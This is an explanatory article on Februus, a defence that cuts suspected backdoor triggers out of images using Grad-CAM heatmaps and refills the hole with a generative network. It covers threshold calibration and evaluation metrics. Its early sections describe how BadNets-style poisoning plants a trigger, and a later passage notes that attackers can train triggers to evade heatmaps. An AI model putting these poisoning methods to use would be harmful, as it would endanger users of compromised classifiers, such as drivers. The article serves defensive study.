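# Februus: removing backdoor triggers from images and restoring the gap by generative inpainting

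## Backdoor triggers and the case for repairing an input

Februus defends image classifiers that may contain a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted during training, that makes a model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a secret pattern, called a trigger, appears in the image. Februus repairs the input images and leaves the model unchanged. For each image, it finds the region that most influences the classifier's decision, cuts that region out, fills the hole using a generative network (a model that produces plausible image content), and passes the repaired image to the classifier.

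Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, then at the University of Adelaide, describe the system in *Februus* (2020). The paper uses the word "Trojan" for what most of the literature calls a backdoor. They posted a first version in August 2019, revised it until September 2020, and presented it that year at the Annual Computer Security Applications Conference (ACSAC). They also released their code and ten backdoored models, built with five different triggers.

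### How an attacker plants a backdoor

The usual example of a backdoor trigger is a sticker on a stop sign. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who lacks the computing power to train a large network and pays someone else to do it. The customer specifies the network's architecture, receives the trained weights, and accepts the model if its accuracy on a private set of validation images reaches some target. A dishonest trainer therefore needs a model that does well on ordinary images but gives wrong outputs on images that carry the trigger.

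Gu and colleagues met both conditions by poisoning the training data. Their classifier, a standard network, locates traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The clean version learned from 8,612 labelled images. For the attack, they copied stop-sign images and pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note and scaled to fit the sign, near the bottom of each sign. They changed the label on each copy from "stop" to "speed limit", then trained the network on the clean and altered images together. The attacker adds no code or extra layers. Training adjusts the weights to fit the examples, so the network learns to label a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit.

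The backdoored network scored 89.3% on clean signs, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network, and it labelled 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. That rate was 93.7% when the trigger was a picture of a flower and 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that the attack can work on a physical sign, but not how often it would.

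With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, although the average over all signs dropped only to 87.1%. A customer who checked each class separately might have become suspicious, but would have needed an honestly trained network for comparison, which the customer was paying someone else to train.

Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because a validation set contains no triggers, so the backdoor barely affects the scores. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes backdoor poisoning, which damages a model on a small set of inputs, from availability poisoning, which damages it on all inputs. Standard performance metrics usually expose availability poisoning because the scores collapse. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) notes that a backdoor would also be exposed if it lowered accuracy on clean images. The paper's backdoored models matched the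 68.49% accuracy of a clean model on ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

A trigger's form matters a great deal for a method that cuts out part of an image. The sticker is visible, local (it occupies one patch of the image) and input-agnostic (the same pattern works on any picture). *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, catalogues the alternatives. Some triggers are nearly invisible. Some are global, such as a faint second image blended into the whole picture, so there is no single region to remove. A sample-specific trigger changes its pattern from image to image. A source-specific trigger, also called a partial backdoor, works only on images from classes the attacker selected, such as the faces of fifty particular people.

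### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Judging a defence against backdoors requires three numbers. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that it classifies correctly. Triggered accuracy is the share of triggered images that it still classifies correctly. Wu and colleagues call this robust accuracy, and other papers use other names.

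*BDFirewall* (2025), which describes a later defence that also purifies inputs, writes the measures out for this setting. Let $f$ be the backdoored classifier, $P$ the repair step, $t$ the attacker's target class, and $y_i$ the true label of image $x_i$. Then, with $\mathbb{I}$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{clean}}|}\sum_{D_{\text{clean}}}\mathbb{I}\big(f(P(x_i))=y_i\big)$$

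$$\text{triggered accuracy}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{trig}}|}\sum_{D_{\text{trig}}}\mathbb{I}\big(f(P(x_i))=y_i\big)$$

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{trig}}|}\sum_{D_{\text{trig}}}\mathbb{I}\big(f(P(x_i))=t\big)$$

The repair applies to clean images too, because the defender does not know which images are clean. If the triggered set excludes images whose true class is the target, attack success rate and triggered accuracy add up to at most 1, and they can easily add up to less. For example, if the model takes a repaired stop sign for a warning sign, the attack has failed but the car still misreads the sign.

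Suppose a tester runs 100 clean images and 100 images of stop signs with stickers through a backdoored model, first without a defence and then with each of four imaginary repair systems.

| | Clean images correct | Triggered signs read as "stop" | Triggered signs read as "speed limit" | Triggered signs read as something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95 | 1 | 98 | 1 |
| Careful repair | 94 | 92 | 2 | 6 |
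| Heavy-handed repair | 70 | 92 | 2 | 6 |
| Blurry repair | 94 | 55 | 2 | 43 |
| Leaky repair | 94 | 55 | 43 | 2 |

The careful and heavy-handed repairs perform identically on stickered signs. Only clean accuracy shows that the heavy-handed one ruins a quarter of ordinary pictures. The blurry repair matches the careful one on clean accuracy and attack success rate, but with it the classifier misses the true sign on almost half of stickered images. Triggered accuracy shows this failure but does not distinguish the blurry repair from the leaky one, under which the attack succeeds 43% of the time.

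Combining the measures into one score hides some of this again. Wu and colleagues report a defence effectiveness rate, which takes the drop in attack success, subtracts the drop in clean accuracy, adds 1 and halves the result (a change in the wrong direction counts as zero). The careful repair scores (0.96 − 0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.975, and so does the blurry one. Their second composite, the robust improvement rate, replaces the drop in attack success with the gain in triggered accuracy. It separates the careful repair (0.95) from the blurry one (0.765), but the leaky repair also scores 0.765.

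Clean accuracy matters especially for a defence that processes every image. If one image in 10,000 carries a trigger, a repair step that lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point causes about 100 new errors for each attack it could stop. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm an attack would do. Misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign could kill someone, while many of the 100 errors might be harmless.

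### Rejecting, retraining or repairing

A defender who suspects a backdoor could inspect each image and reject the suspicious ones. Wu and colleagues list several detectors that could be used this way, among them STRIP and SentiNet, both of which predate the published version of Februus. Rejection is often enough for a face scanner at an office door, since a guard can look at the person. But a car approaching a junction still has to decide whether to stop, and if its system refuses to classify a suspicious sign, the car loses the sign's information just as it would if the system misclassified it. An attacker could also exploit rejection by putting stickers on enough signs to leave the car with none it can use. Februus instead repairs the image. Its project page shows a stop sign with a sticker that a backdoored model classifies as a 100 km/h limit, and the same model classifies the sign correctly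 after the repair.

The case for repairing an input is weaker than it may sound. Rejecting the input at least gives a warning, and a car could respond by slowing down. A repair always yields an answer, and when a bad repair makes that answer wrong, nothing marks it as wrong. A designer could do both, repairing the image and raising an alarm when the repair changes the label, although a clean image whose label changed would then cause a false alarm.

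The other option is to fix the model. Defenders can prune it, deleting the neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, or fine-tune it, training it further on clean examples. Both have drawbacks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) stopped pruning once clean accuracy fell by more than 5%, because pruning too far makes the model useless as well as removing the backdoor. It also notes that fine-tuning always works if it goes on long enough, since it then amounts to training the model again. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* reports a roughly linear trade-off between keeping clean accuracy and weakening the backdoor for several of the defences it tried. The exception it names is *Neural Cleanse*, which did not reduce clean accuracy much.

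Partial retraining can leave the backdoor in place. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs, which is how many people adapt a downloaded model. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger still lowered the backdoored network's accuracy because the earlier layers, which were not retrained, still responded to it.

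Retraining also requires the customer to have labelled data and computing power, and the customer hired an outside trainer because it lacked computing power. Repairing inputs avoids these requirements, but the backdoor stays in the model. The system must therefore process every image for as long as the model is in use, whereas a successful retraining is needed only once. One missed trigger is enough for the attack to succeed.

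### What Februus assumes

The attacker in the Februus threat model controls training, as in *BadNets*, and may choose any trigger and any target class, but is more limited afterwards. The trigger is a visible object of limited size that someone could place in a real scene, such as a Post-it note, a flower, a flag on a shirt or a tattoo on a face, and it works on any input. The designers built Februus for these input-agnostic triggers, though they also tried harder cases, including partial backdoors. A small object that can override everything else in any picture must strongly influence the classifier's decision, and Februus looks for that influence. A faint pattern spread over the whole image falls outside this threat model.

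The attacker also has no hand in training the network that fills the holes. The defender trains it.

That defender receives a finished model and does not know whether it contains a backdoor, what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. They need white-box access, meaning they can read the model's internals, because the removal step uses gradients, which measure how a small change inside the network would alter its output. A customer who only gets predictions from a cloud service lacks this access and could not run Februus as designed. *BDFirewall* proposes a black-box defence for this case, which needs only the model's predictions.

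Februus also needs two sets of images. One is a set of clean, unlabelled pictures for training the generative network. In the Februus experiments, these were the classifiers' own training images, untouched and with the labels removed, and they ranged in number from 4,591 Belgian traffic signs to 50,000 small photographs. The pictures must be clean because a generator trained on pictures from the same public source that the attacker had poisoned might learn to paint triggers back in.

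The second set is a held-out test set, which needs labels because the defender uses it to set the removal threshold that decides how much of a picture to cut. The defender chooses this threshold by checking how far classification accuracy falls on the test images. Doan and colleagues advertise Februus as working without "costly labeled data", which is accurate for the generator and for the repair of each image, but not for setting the threshold. The requirement is modest, since the customer in *BadNets* already has a labelled validation set, which it needed to decide whether to accept the model.

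## How Februus finds and cuts out a suspected trigger

The removal step takes one image and the suspect classifier, and returns the same image with a patch painted over. Februus chooses the patch with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to draw a heatmap of the image regions that influenced a classifier's decision. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM to help people see why a network had chosen a label. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) then used it to look for malicious patches, and Doan and colleagues name that paper as their inspiration.

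### From a label to a heatmap

The classifiers are convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. Filters in late layers respond to complex patterns such as parts of objects. After the last convolutional layer, many networks mix all the positions in fully connected layers, which lose the information about where things were. Grad-CAM therefore uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer, the latest ones that still show where patterns appear in the image.

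Februus first runs the classifier to get the predicted class $c$ and its raw score $y^c$, which the network computes before softmax turns the scores of all classes into probabilities. A probability would work poorly here because it hardly responds to small changes when the network is almost certain. At a probability of 0.99, its slope with respect to the class's raw score is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01.

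Next comes a backward pass. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of the last convolutional layer and $A^k_{ij}$ its value in row $i$ and column $j$. The derivative of $y^c$ with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ measures how much the class score would change if that one value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over the $Z$ positions of the map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

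A positive $\alpha^c_k$ means that more of the $k$-th pattern would raise the score of class $c$. The averaging discards any information about where in the map the gradient was strong, and the map's own values supply the location in the next step, which adds up the weighted maps:

$$L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(x,0)$$

$L^c$ is the heatmap. ReLU sets negative sums to zero. A negative sum means the content at that position counts against class $c$, often because it belongs to another class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without ReLU, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than class $c$ and located objects less accurately. In their example photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the one for "boxer" covers the dog.

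Doan and colleagues reprint both formulas in slightly different notation. They index the feature maps from 1 to $L-1$, where $L$ is the number of layers in the network. This looks like a mistake, since the sum has to run over all the maps of one layer, as it does in the original.

The heatmap has the same coarse grid as the feature maps, 14×14 cells for the VGG-16 network that Doan and colleagues used on faces. Their face images measure 224×224 pixels, so each cell stands for a square 16 pixels wide. Februus scales the values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Call the result $H$, and write $H_p$ for its value at pixel $p$. The removal threshold $\tau$ then decides which pixels go:

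$$M_p=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } H_p>\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad x'=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot g$$

Here $x$ is the image, $M$ the mask, $g$ a neutral colour, $\odot$ pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $x'$ the image passed to the generative network. Painting over the region with $g$ removes the trigger's pixels but leaves a blank patch, which the classifier was not trained on. Doan and colleagues report that removing the trigger without repairing the image can reduce performance by as much as 10%.

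The procedure needs little computation, only one forward pass and part of one backward pass. Although it uses gradients, Doan and colleagues call their setting black-box, by which they mean that the defender has no information about the network or the Trojan.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A 32×32-pixel picture shows a stop sign with a large sticker in the lower right quarter, and a backdoored classifier labels it "speed limit". The last convolutional layer has only two feature maps, where a real one has hundreds. The first map responds to the sticker's pattern and the second to white lettering on red:

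$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&2&1&0\\0&1&6&8\\0&0&4&6\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&2&0\\2&4&4&2\\2&4&2&0\\0&2&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A 4×4 grid is realistic for pictures this small. The network that Doan and colleagues trained on German traffic signs halves the width and height of a 32×32 image three times before its last convolutional layer, which leaves 4×4 cells if the convolutions don't change the size.

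Suppose the backward pass from the "speed limit" score gives these gradients:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&2&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0&0\\-1&-1&0&0\\0&-1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first set adds up to 8 and the second to −4. Dividing by the 16 positions gives the weights $\alpha_1=0.5$ and $\alpha_2=-0.25$. The sticker's pattern speaks for "speed limit", and the lettering speaks against it. The weighted sum is

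$$0.5A^1-0.25A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5&-0.5&0\\-0.5&0&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&2.5&4\\0&-0.5&2&3\end{pmatrix}$$

ReLU turns every negative entry into zero. The largest remaining value is 4, and dividing by it gives the scaled heatmap:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.125&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0.625&1\\0&0&0.5&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

Of the sixteen cells, only the four in the lower right exceed the removal threshold of 0.4. Each cell stands for 8×8 pixels, so the mask is a 16×16-pixel square. Februus paints over this square, which covers the sticker.

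Other thresholds do worse. A threshold of 0.6 leaves the cell with value 0.5 in place, so a quarter of the sticker stays in the picture, which may be enough to set off the backdoor. A threshold of 0.1 removes the whole sticker but also removes a harmless square in the top left corner.

Enlarging the grid shifts the edges of the hole slightly. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge their heatmaps by bilinear interpolation, so the values change gradually from one cell's centre to the next. In the example, with the threshold at 0.4, the hole would then extend about one pixel above the hottest cell and stop about one pixel short of the left edge of the 0.625 cell. That could matter for a trigger only a few pixels wide.

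The paper does not describe how Februus enlarges the heatmap. More importantly, it describes replacing the hot region with a "neutralized-color box" without making clear whether the hole follows the outline of the hot cells or is a rectangle around them. If the hole follows the outline, the example behaves as described above. If it is a rectangle, then at a threshold of 0.6 it includes the fourth sticker cell, and Februus removes the whole trigger. At 0.1, a single rectangle around all five hot cells would cover the entire picture.

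The released code has to settle such points. Doan and colleagues divide it into four folders, one per classification task, each with a script that runs Februus on the whole test set and a notebook that goes through the method step by step. The instructions end with a reminder to add the training code. secartifacts, a site that lists the results of code reviews for security conferences, rates the package "Functional", which means that reviewers found it documented, consistent and complete, according to the conference's own page, ACSAC's *Artifacts*. The rating does not guarantee that the masks in the code match the paper's description in every detail, so anyone who wants to reproduce them exactly should read the scripts.

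### Why the trigger should be the hottest region

The attacker's relabelled training pictures share only the input-agnostic trigger, so training strengthens the connection between the trigger's features and the target class. Those features should then dominate the heatmap.

For one type of network, this can be made more precise. Some networks average each feature map over all positions and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. ResNet18, which Doan and colleagues used for Belgian traffic signs, is built this way. With $w^c_k$ as the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$, the score (leaving aside a constant) is

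$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is the contribution of position $(i,j)$. For these networks, Selvaraju and colleagues show that the Grad-CAM weights equal $w^c_k$ up to a constant factor, so the heatmap before ReLU splits the score exactly among the positions. If a sticker raises the target class's score, the rise must come from positions whose features the sticker changed. The rest of the picture shows something else and usually gives the target class little support, so the changed positions should stand out in the heatmap.

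This is an empirical pattern, and several things can break it. A single cell of the last layer often responds to an area of the image much wider than the square it stands for, so a sticker can change features some distance away. In networks with several fully connected layers, such as the face classifier, the score does not split so neatly, and the Grad-CAM weights are only a linear approximation around the image at hand. A trigger could also work by lowering the score of the true class while leaving the target's score unchanged. Grad-CAM would then show nothing at the trigger, because it uses only the predicted class's score.

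Experiments are needed to show whether real backdoors behave as expected. Doan and colleagues plotted the features that a clean and a backdoored network computed for small photographs. The two networks arranged clean images in similar ways, while the trigger moved images towards the target class. This shows that the trigger has a strong effect, but not that the effect comes from one region of the image. In their heatmap of a face with a trigger on it, which the network mistook for another person, the trigger is the most important region.

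Chou and colleagues offer better evidence, because their detector can only work if Grad-CAM finds the malicious patch. On a backdoored face classifier, the trigger fooled the network in 368 of 400 pictures, and the detector caught 365 of those. When they put two patches into one image, the masks covered both 97.4% of the time. The detector did worse on the backdoored traffic-sign network from *BadNets*, where it caught 114 of 134 successful attacks that used a flower on a stop sign. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the coarser heatmap, which had 12×12 cells instead of the face network's 16×16, so the masks probably included regions unrelated to the attack. Februus has the same problem, and its grids for 32-pixel images have far fewer than 12×12 cells.

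Another of their experiments tests whether a patch's heatmap can shrink without weakening the attack. They took a printed patch that makes an ordinary network classify images as a toaster and added noise to it to shrink its heatmap. As the heatmap shrank, the patch fooled the network less often. They conclude that Grad-CAM picks up something a patch needs in order to work on any picture.

The conclusion only partly applies to backdoors. Someone making an adversarial patch can't change the network, but a backdoor attacker trains it and can try to hide the trigger from the heatmap during training, as Doan and colleagues did when they attacked their own system. The argument is also weaker for triggers that spread across the whole image or work only in combination with certain faces.

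### What happens to a clean image

Grad-CAM explains the network's prediction, which is usually correct on a clean image, so the hottest region is normally the object itself. Suppose the sticker in the worked example were gone, so that the first feature map is all zeros and the network correctly predicts "stop". If the second map's weight for "stop" is 0.5, the scaled heatmap is $A^2$ divided by 4. Ten of its sixteen cells exceed the threshold of 0.4, so Februus would paint over more than 60% of the image, including all of the lettering. A threshold of 0.6 would remove only three cells, but it left a quarter of the sticker in place on the triggered image.

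Februus scales each heatmap to the range from 0 to 1, so the hottest point gets the value 1 however weak its influence was before scaling. Any threshold below 1 therefore removes something from every image, except one whose heatmap is all zeros. Comparing raw values with a fixed limit could leave an image with no outstanding region untouched, but such a limit would be hard to set because raw values differ between classes and networks.

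A clean image is in one respect harder to repair than a triggered one. Cutting a sticker out of a stop sign leaves most of the sign intact, but on a clean image Februus removes the evidence for the correct label. Classifying the image correctly then depends on how well the generative network can rebuild the object from its surroundings, or on whether enough of the object lies outside the hole.

Grad-CAM does not locate objects very precisely either. Selvaraju and colleagues tested it on ImageNet photographs by keeping the parts of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drawing a box around the largest connected piece. VGG-16 chose the wrong class for 30.4% of the pictures, and for 56.5% either the class was wrong or the box did not match the object. So the network classified about 70 of every 100 pictures correctly, and the box missed the object in about 26 of those 70. This imprecision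 can hurt Februus, but it can also help, because a hole that covers only part of an object leaves the rest for the classifier to use.

### What Februus took from SentiNet

SentiNet, a detector by Chou and colleagues, starts with the same heatmap, cut at 15% of its maximum. In one of their examples, the heatmap of a triggered picture covered both the trigger and the person's real face. To separate the two, they split the picture into segments, run the classifier on each, and collect the other classes that it proposes with the most confidence. They draw a heatmap for each of these classes and subtract it from the first one, which leaves the trigger.

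SentiNet then tests whether the remaining region is malicious by pasting it onto 100 clean images and counting how many the classifier assigns to the suspicious class. A trigger changes the classification of most images, while a small harmless object rarely does. A large region could cause errors just by covering part of the image, so SentiNet repeats the test with random noise of the same size in the same place. It reports an attack if the region changes the classifier's answers and the noise does not. Across the experiments, the reported average rate was 96.2% for correct alarms and 95.4% for correctly passed clean images.

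Doan and colleagues kept SentiNet's heatmap, but Februus does not subtract the heatmaps of other classes, so in a picture of a face it could cut out part of the person along with the trigger. It also does not paste regions onto other images or decide whether an attack has taken place. It cuts a hole in every image, and the generative network fills it. SentiNet uses a fixed threshold of 15%. Februus lets the defender tune the threshold for each classifier, but still applies one value to every image. *Saliuitl* (2025), a system for recovering from adversarial patches, lists reliance on fixed thresholds among the basic faults of earlier methods and combines several thresholds instead.

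In SentiNet, Chou and colleagues had already written that one can hope to recover the true class by running the classifier on a segment that contains no part of the attack. They used this only to find other classes to consider, whereas the whole purpose of Februus is to recover the true class.

Dropping the tests also saves a lot of time. Doan and colleagues report that Februus takes 29.86 milliseconds on face recognition, its slowest task, while SentiNet takes 23.3 seconds, about 800 times as long. The gap is smaller with the times that Chou and colleagues report for SentiNet. They measured 2 seconds for splitting the picture into segments, 0.4 seconds for Grad-CAM and 2.5 seconds for running the test images, and they expected a better implementation to cut the last figure to 0.1 seconds. The total would then be 2.5 seconds, which is still a long time for a car approaching a junction and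 about 80 times as long as Februus takes. A different graphics card accounts for some of that difference.

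## How the removal threshold is chosen

A removal threshold that is too high leaves part of the trigger in the image, and one that is too low removes content the classifier needs. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a backdoored classifier may still choose the attacker's class when only parts of a complex trigger remain.

Sun and colleagues built a rival defence and compared it with Februus. One of their tests used a coloured 3×3-pixel square as the trigger on small pictures of German traffic signs. With Februus's threshold at 0.8, the attack still worked on 26.7% of triggered signs, and the classifier read 70.2% of them correctly. At 0.7 the figures were 4.3% and 89.1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 cut the attack's success rate to 0.9%, but accuracy on triggered signs also fell, to 86.2%, presumably because the larger hole destroyed more of each sign. On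 clean images, a larger hole brings no benefit.

### The calibration rule

Doan and colleagues set the threshold once for each classifier, before the system goes into use. The defender runs Februus on the labelled test images at several thresholds and measures the classifier's accuracy at each. The rule then selects the threshold that removes the most while accuracy falls by less than 2%. With $a_0$ as the accuracy on the untouched test images and $a(\tau)$ as the accuracy on the same images after Februus has processed them at threshold $\tau$, the choice is

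$$\tau^*=\min\{\tau : a_0-a(\tau)<0.02\}$$

The 2% could mean percentage points or a share of the original accuracy, but the difference is small. For a classifier that starts at 96.78%, 2% of that accuracy is 1.94 percentage points.

Since the purpose is to protect the accuracy of the whole system, $a(\tau)$ should be measured after inpainting. The threshold then depends on the generative network as well as the classifier. If the generator rebuilds objects well, accuracy stays high even with larger holes, so the rule allows a lower threshold and more thorough removal.

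In an earlier version of the paper, Doan and colleagues call the threshold a security parameter that a defender can adjust to suit the application. They also say that choosing it automatically makes the removal step "parameter-free", which is an overstatement because the defender still has to choose the 2% budget. Still, a budget is easier to choose than a heatmap value, because someone who runs a door scanner can say how many extra rejected employees are tolerable but wouldn't know what a heatmap value of 0.7 means.

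The rule produced these thresholds for the four classifiers:

| Dataset | Pictures | Size in pixels | Classes | Removal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | small photographs | 32×32 | 10 | 0.7 |
| VGGFace2 | faces | 224×224 | 170 | 0.7 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 32×32 | 43 | 0.8 |
| BTSR | Belgian traffic signs | 224×224 | 62 | 0.5 |

A lower threshold lets more pixels qualify for removal, so the Belgian classifier's 0.5 is the most aggressive setting in the table and the German classifier's 0.8 the mildest. Doan and colleagues' phrase "maximum sensitivity" can mislead because it suggests picking the highest number. The earlier version of the paper is clearer, since it describes setting the threshold "to the lowest (highest sensitivity)" value that maintains the network's performance. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, lower values generally raised triggered accuracy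 and reduced clean accuracy, which is consistent with this reading. Anyone working with the released code can check the direction by running one picture at 0.5 and at 0.8 and comparing the holes.

Image size does not explain the differences between the four thresholds, which are 0.7 and 0.5 for the large pictures and 0.7 and 0.8 for the small ones. German signs may be hard to repair because several classes are speed limits that differ by a single digit, which covers only a few pixels in a 32×32 picture. The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Februus removes the least from German signs, yet their clean accuracy fell the most of the four datasets, from 96.78% to 95.13%, a drop of 1.65 points that nearly uses up the budget.

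Accuracy on clean faces fell by far less than the 2% limit, at least in the earlier version of the paper, where it went from 91.86% to 91.74%. If the threshold was already 0.7 in that version, the limit should have allowed a larger region to be removed, unless accuracy dropped sharply just below 0.7. The thresholds are all multiples of 0.1, and a search in steps that coarse can easily stop before reaching the limit.

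All four values are far above SentiNet's fixed 15%. SentiNet can use a larger mask because it only tests the masked region, whereas Februus has to classify what is left of the image.

### A worked calibration

Suppose a defender has 1,000 labelled test images, and the suspect classifier gets 960 of them right without Februus. The figures below are invented. The last two columns show how often an attack would succeed if the classifier had been trained to respond to a small sticker or to a large one with several parts. The defender has no triggered images, so cannot fill in those columns.

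| Threshold | Average share of picture removed | Clean images correct | Drop in accuracy | Hidden: attack success, small sticker | Hidden: attack success, large sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6% | 956 | 0.4 points | 30% | 97% |
| 0.7 | 11% | 951 | 0.9 points | 6% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 18% | 944 | 1.6 points | 1% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 910 | 5.0 points | 0% | 3% |

The three highest thresholds stay within the budget. The rule selects 0.6 because it removes more than the other two. "Maximum sensitivity" here means removing the most, not using the highest threshold, which is 0.8.

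At 0.6, Februus stops nearly every attack that uses the small sticker but fails on most attacks that use the large one. The calibration doesn't reveal this difference, because the first four columns are the same in both cases. The rule limits how much the defence degrades performance on clean images, but doesn't measure whether the trigger is gone. For protection, it relies on the trigger being the hottest part of the heatmap, so that any reasonable threshold will catch it. A defender could plant their own trigger in a copy of the classifier and test how well Februus removes it, but the attacker's trigger might behave differently.

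If Doan and colleagues calibrated the threshold on the same test images that they used to report accuracy, the calibration guaranteed that accuracy on clean images would drop by less than 2%. The attack success rates are more informative, because nothing in the calibration forced them to be low.

The budget also applies to the average over all classes, which can hide a large loss in one of them. If every class has equally many images, three of the 170 people in the face dataset make up 1.8% of the images. The rule could therefore accept a threshold at which the system no longer recognises those three at all, provided that the other 167 lose nothing. With 43 kinds of traffic sign, the budget would allow the system to misclassify about 86% of the pictures in one class. These are extreme cases, but if a class is identified by one small detail, such as a digit, Grad-CAM would mark that detail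 for removal. The defender already has the labels needed to check each class separately, which would reveal such losses.

A small test set also makes the measured accuracy drop unreliable. Suppose Februus causes 12 new errors and corrects 4 old ones among 500 test images. The measured drop is 8 images, or 1.6%, which is within the budget. Its standard error is roughly the square root of the number of changed images divided by the total, here $\sqrt{16}/500$, or 0.8%, so the true drop could easily be 3%. With the same proportions on the 12,630 test images of the German dataset, the standard error is about 0.16%, and the check becomes reliable.

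### Calibrating without labels

Calibration is the only step of Februus that needs labels, but a defender could avoid them by running unlabelled clean images through the classifier with and without Februus, then choosing the lowest threshold at which fewer than 2% of predictions change. Accuracy on those images would then fall by less than 2 percentage points, because a correct prediction can only become incorrect if it changes. This rule is stricter than the original because it also counts predictions that change from one wrong class to another and those that the repair corrects. The threshold would therefore tend to be higher and leave more of the trigger behind.

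Even this needs a collection of clean pictures and time to calibrate. Sun and colleagues studied a setting with neither, where images arrive one by one and the defender has no other data. To compare their method with Februus, they needed another way to choose a threshold.

### How a later comparison chose the threshold

They tried thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for each attack and reported the result with the highest average of clean accuracy and triggered accuracy. They found Februus "quite sensitive to this parameter", and the best value differed between tasks. Grad-CAM did not suit their deeper networks, so they replaced it with two later variants, XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. They also first looked for the layer that gave the best heatmaps in each network.

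Their results for a white trigger of 2×2 pixels on German traffic signs, with Grad-CAM++, show how much the threshold matters. The last column is the average that they used for the selection, calculated from the other figures:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Attack success rate | Average of clean and triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.5% | 4.4% | 95.5% | 51.5% |
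| 0.8 | 83.6% | 22.4% | 77.3% | 53.0% |
| 0.7 | 65.5% | 79.2% | 18.4% | 72.4% |
| 0.6 | 45.0% | 91.5% | 1.6% | 68.3% |

The selected threshold is 0.7. The calibration rule of Doan and colleagues would have rejected all three values, since even 0.8 lowers clean accuracy by 14.9 points. It would have required a threshold above 0.8, where the attack probably succeeds on more than three quarters of triggered signs. For this classifier, no threshold both meets the rule's limit on accuracy loss and removes the trigger. A defender who followed the rule would have lost little accuracy on clean images but stopped few attacks.

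The same threshold of 0.8 lowered accuracy by only 1.65 points in the original experiments on German traffic signs. The networks and heatmap methods were different, so a threshold chosen for one classifier can't simply be reused on another. The heatmap method alone can make a large difference. On CIFAR10 with a one-pixel coloured trigger, a threshold of 0.6 gave a clean accuracy of 92.0% with XGrad-CAM and 74.7% with Grad-CAM++.

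The rule would have worked well for that CIFAR10 attack with XGrad-CAM. Clean accuracy was 93.7% without a defence. At thresholds of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, it fell to 93.3%, 92.8% and 92.0%, all within the budget, while the attack success rate fell much faster, from 33.0% to 16.2% to 7.8%. The rule would have set the threshold at 0.6 or lower. The published CIFAR10 value of 0.7 would have let through about twice as many attacks as 0.6.

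Choosing the threshold after seeing the results gives Februus an advantage that no real defender has. To calculate triggered accuracy, Sun and colleagues needed triggered images and their true labels, whereas the original rule requires only labelled clean images. Their own method used the same settings in every experiment. If Februus still scores lower on the average used to select the threshold, its advantage makes the comparison more convincing. Picking the best of several results can also inflate the score by chance. If three thresholds were equally good and their measured scores differed only by random error, the highest score would on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above the true value. This effect is probably small here, because the scores for CIFAR10 and the German signs are averages over 14 runs.

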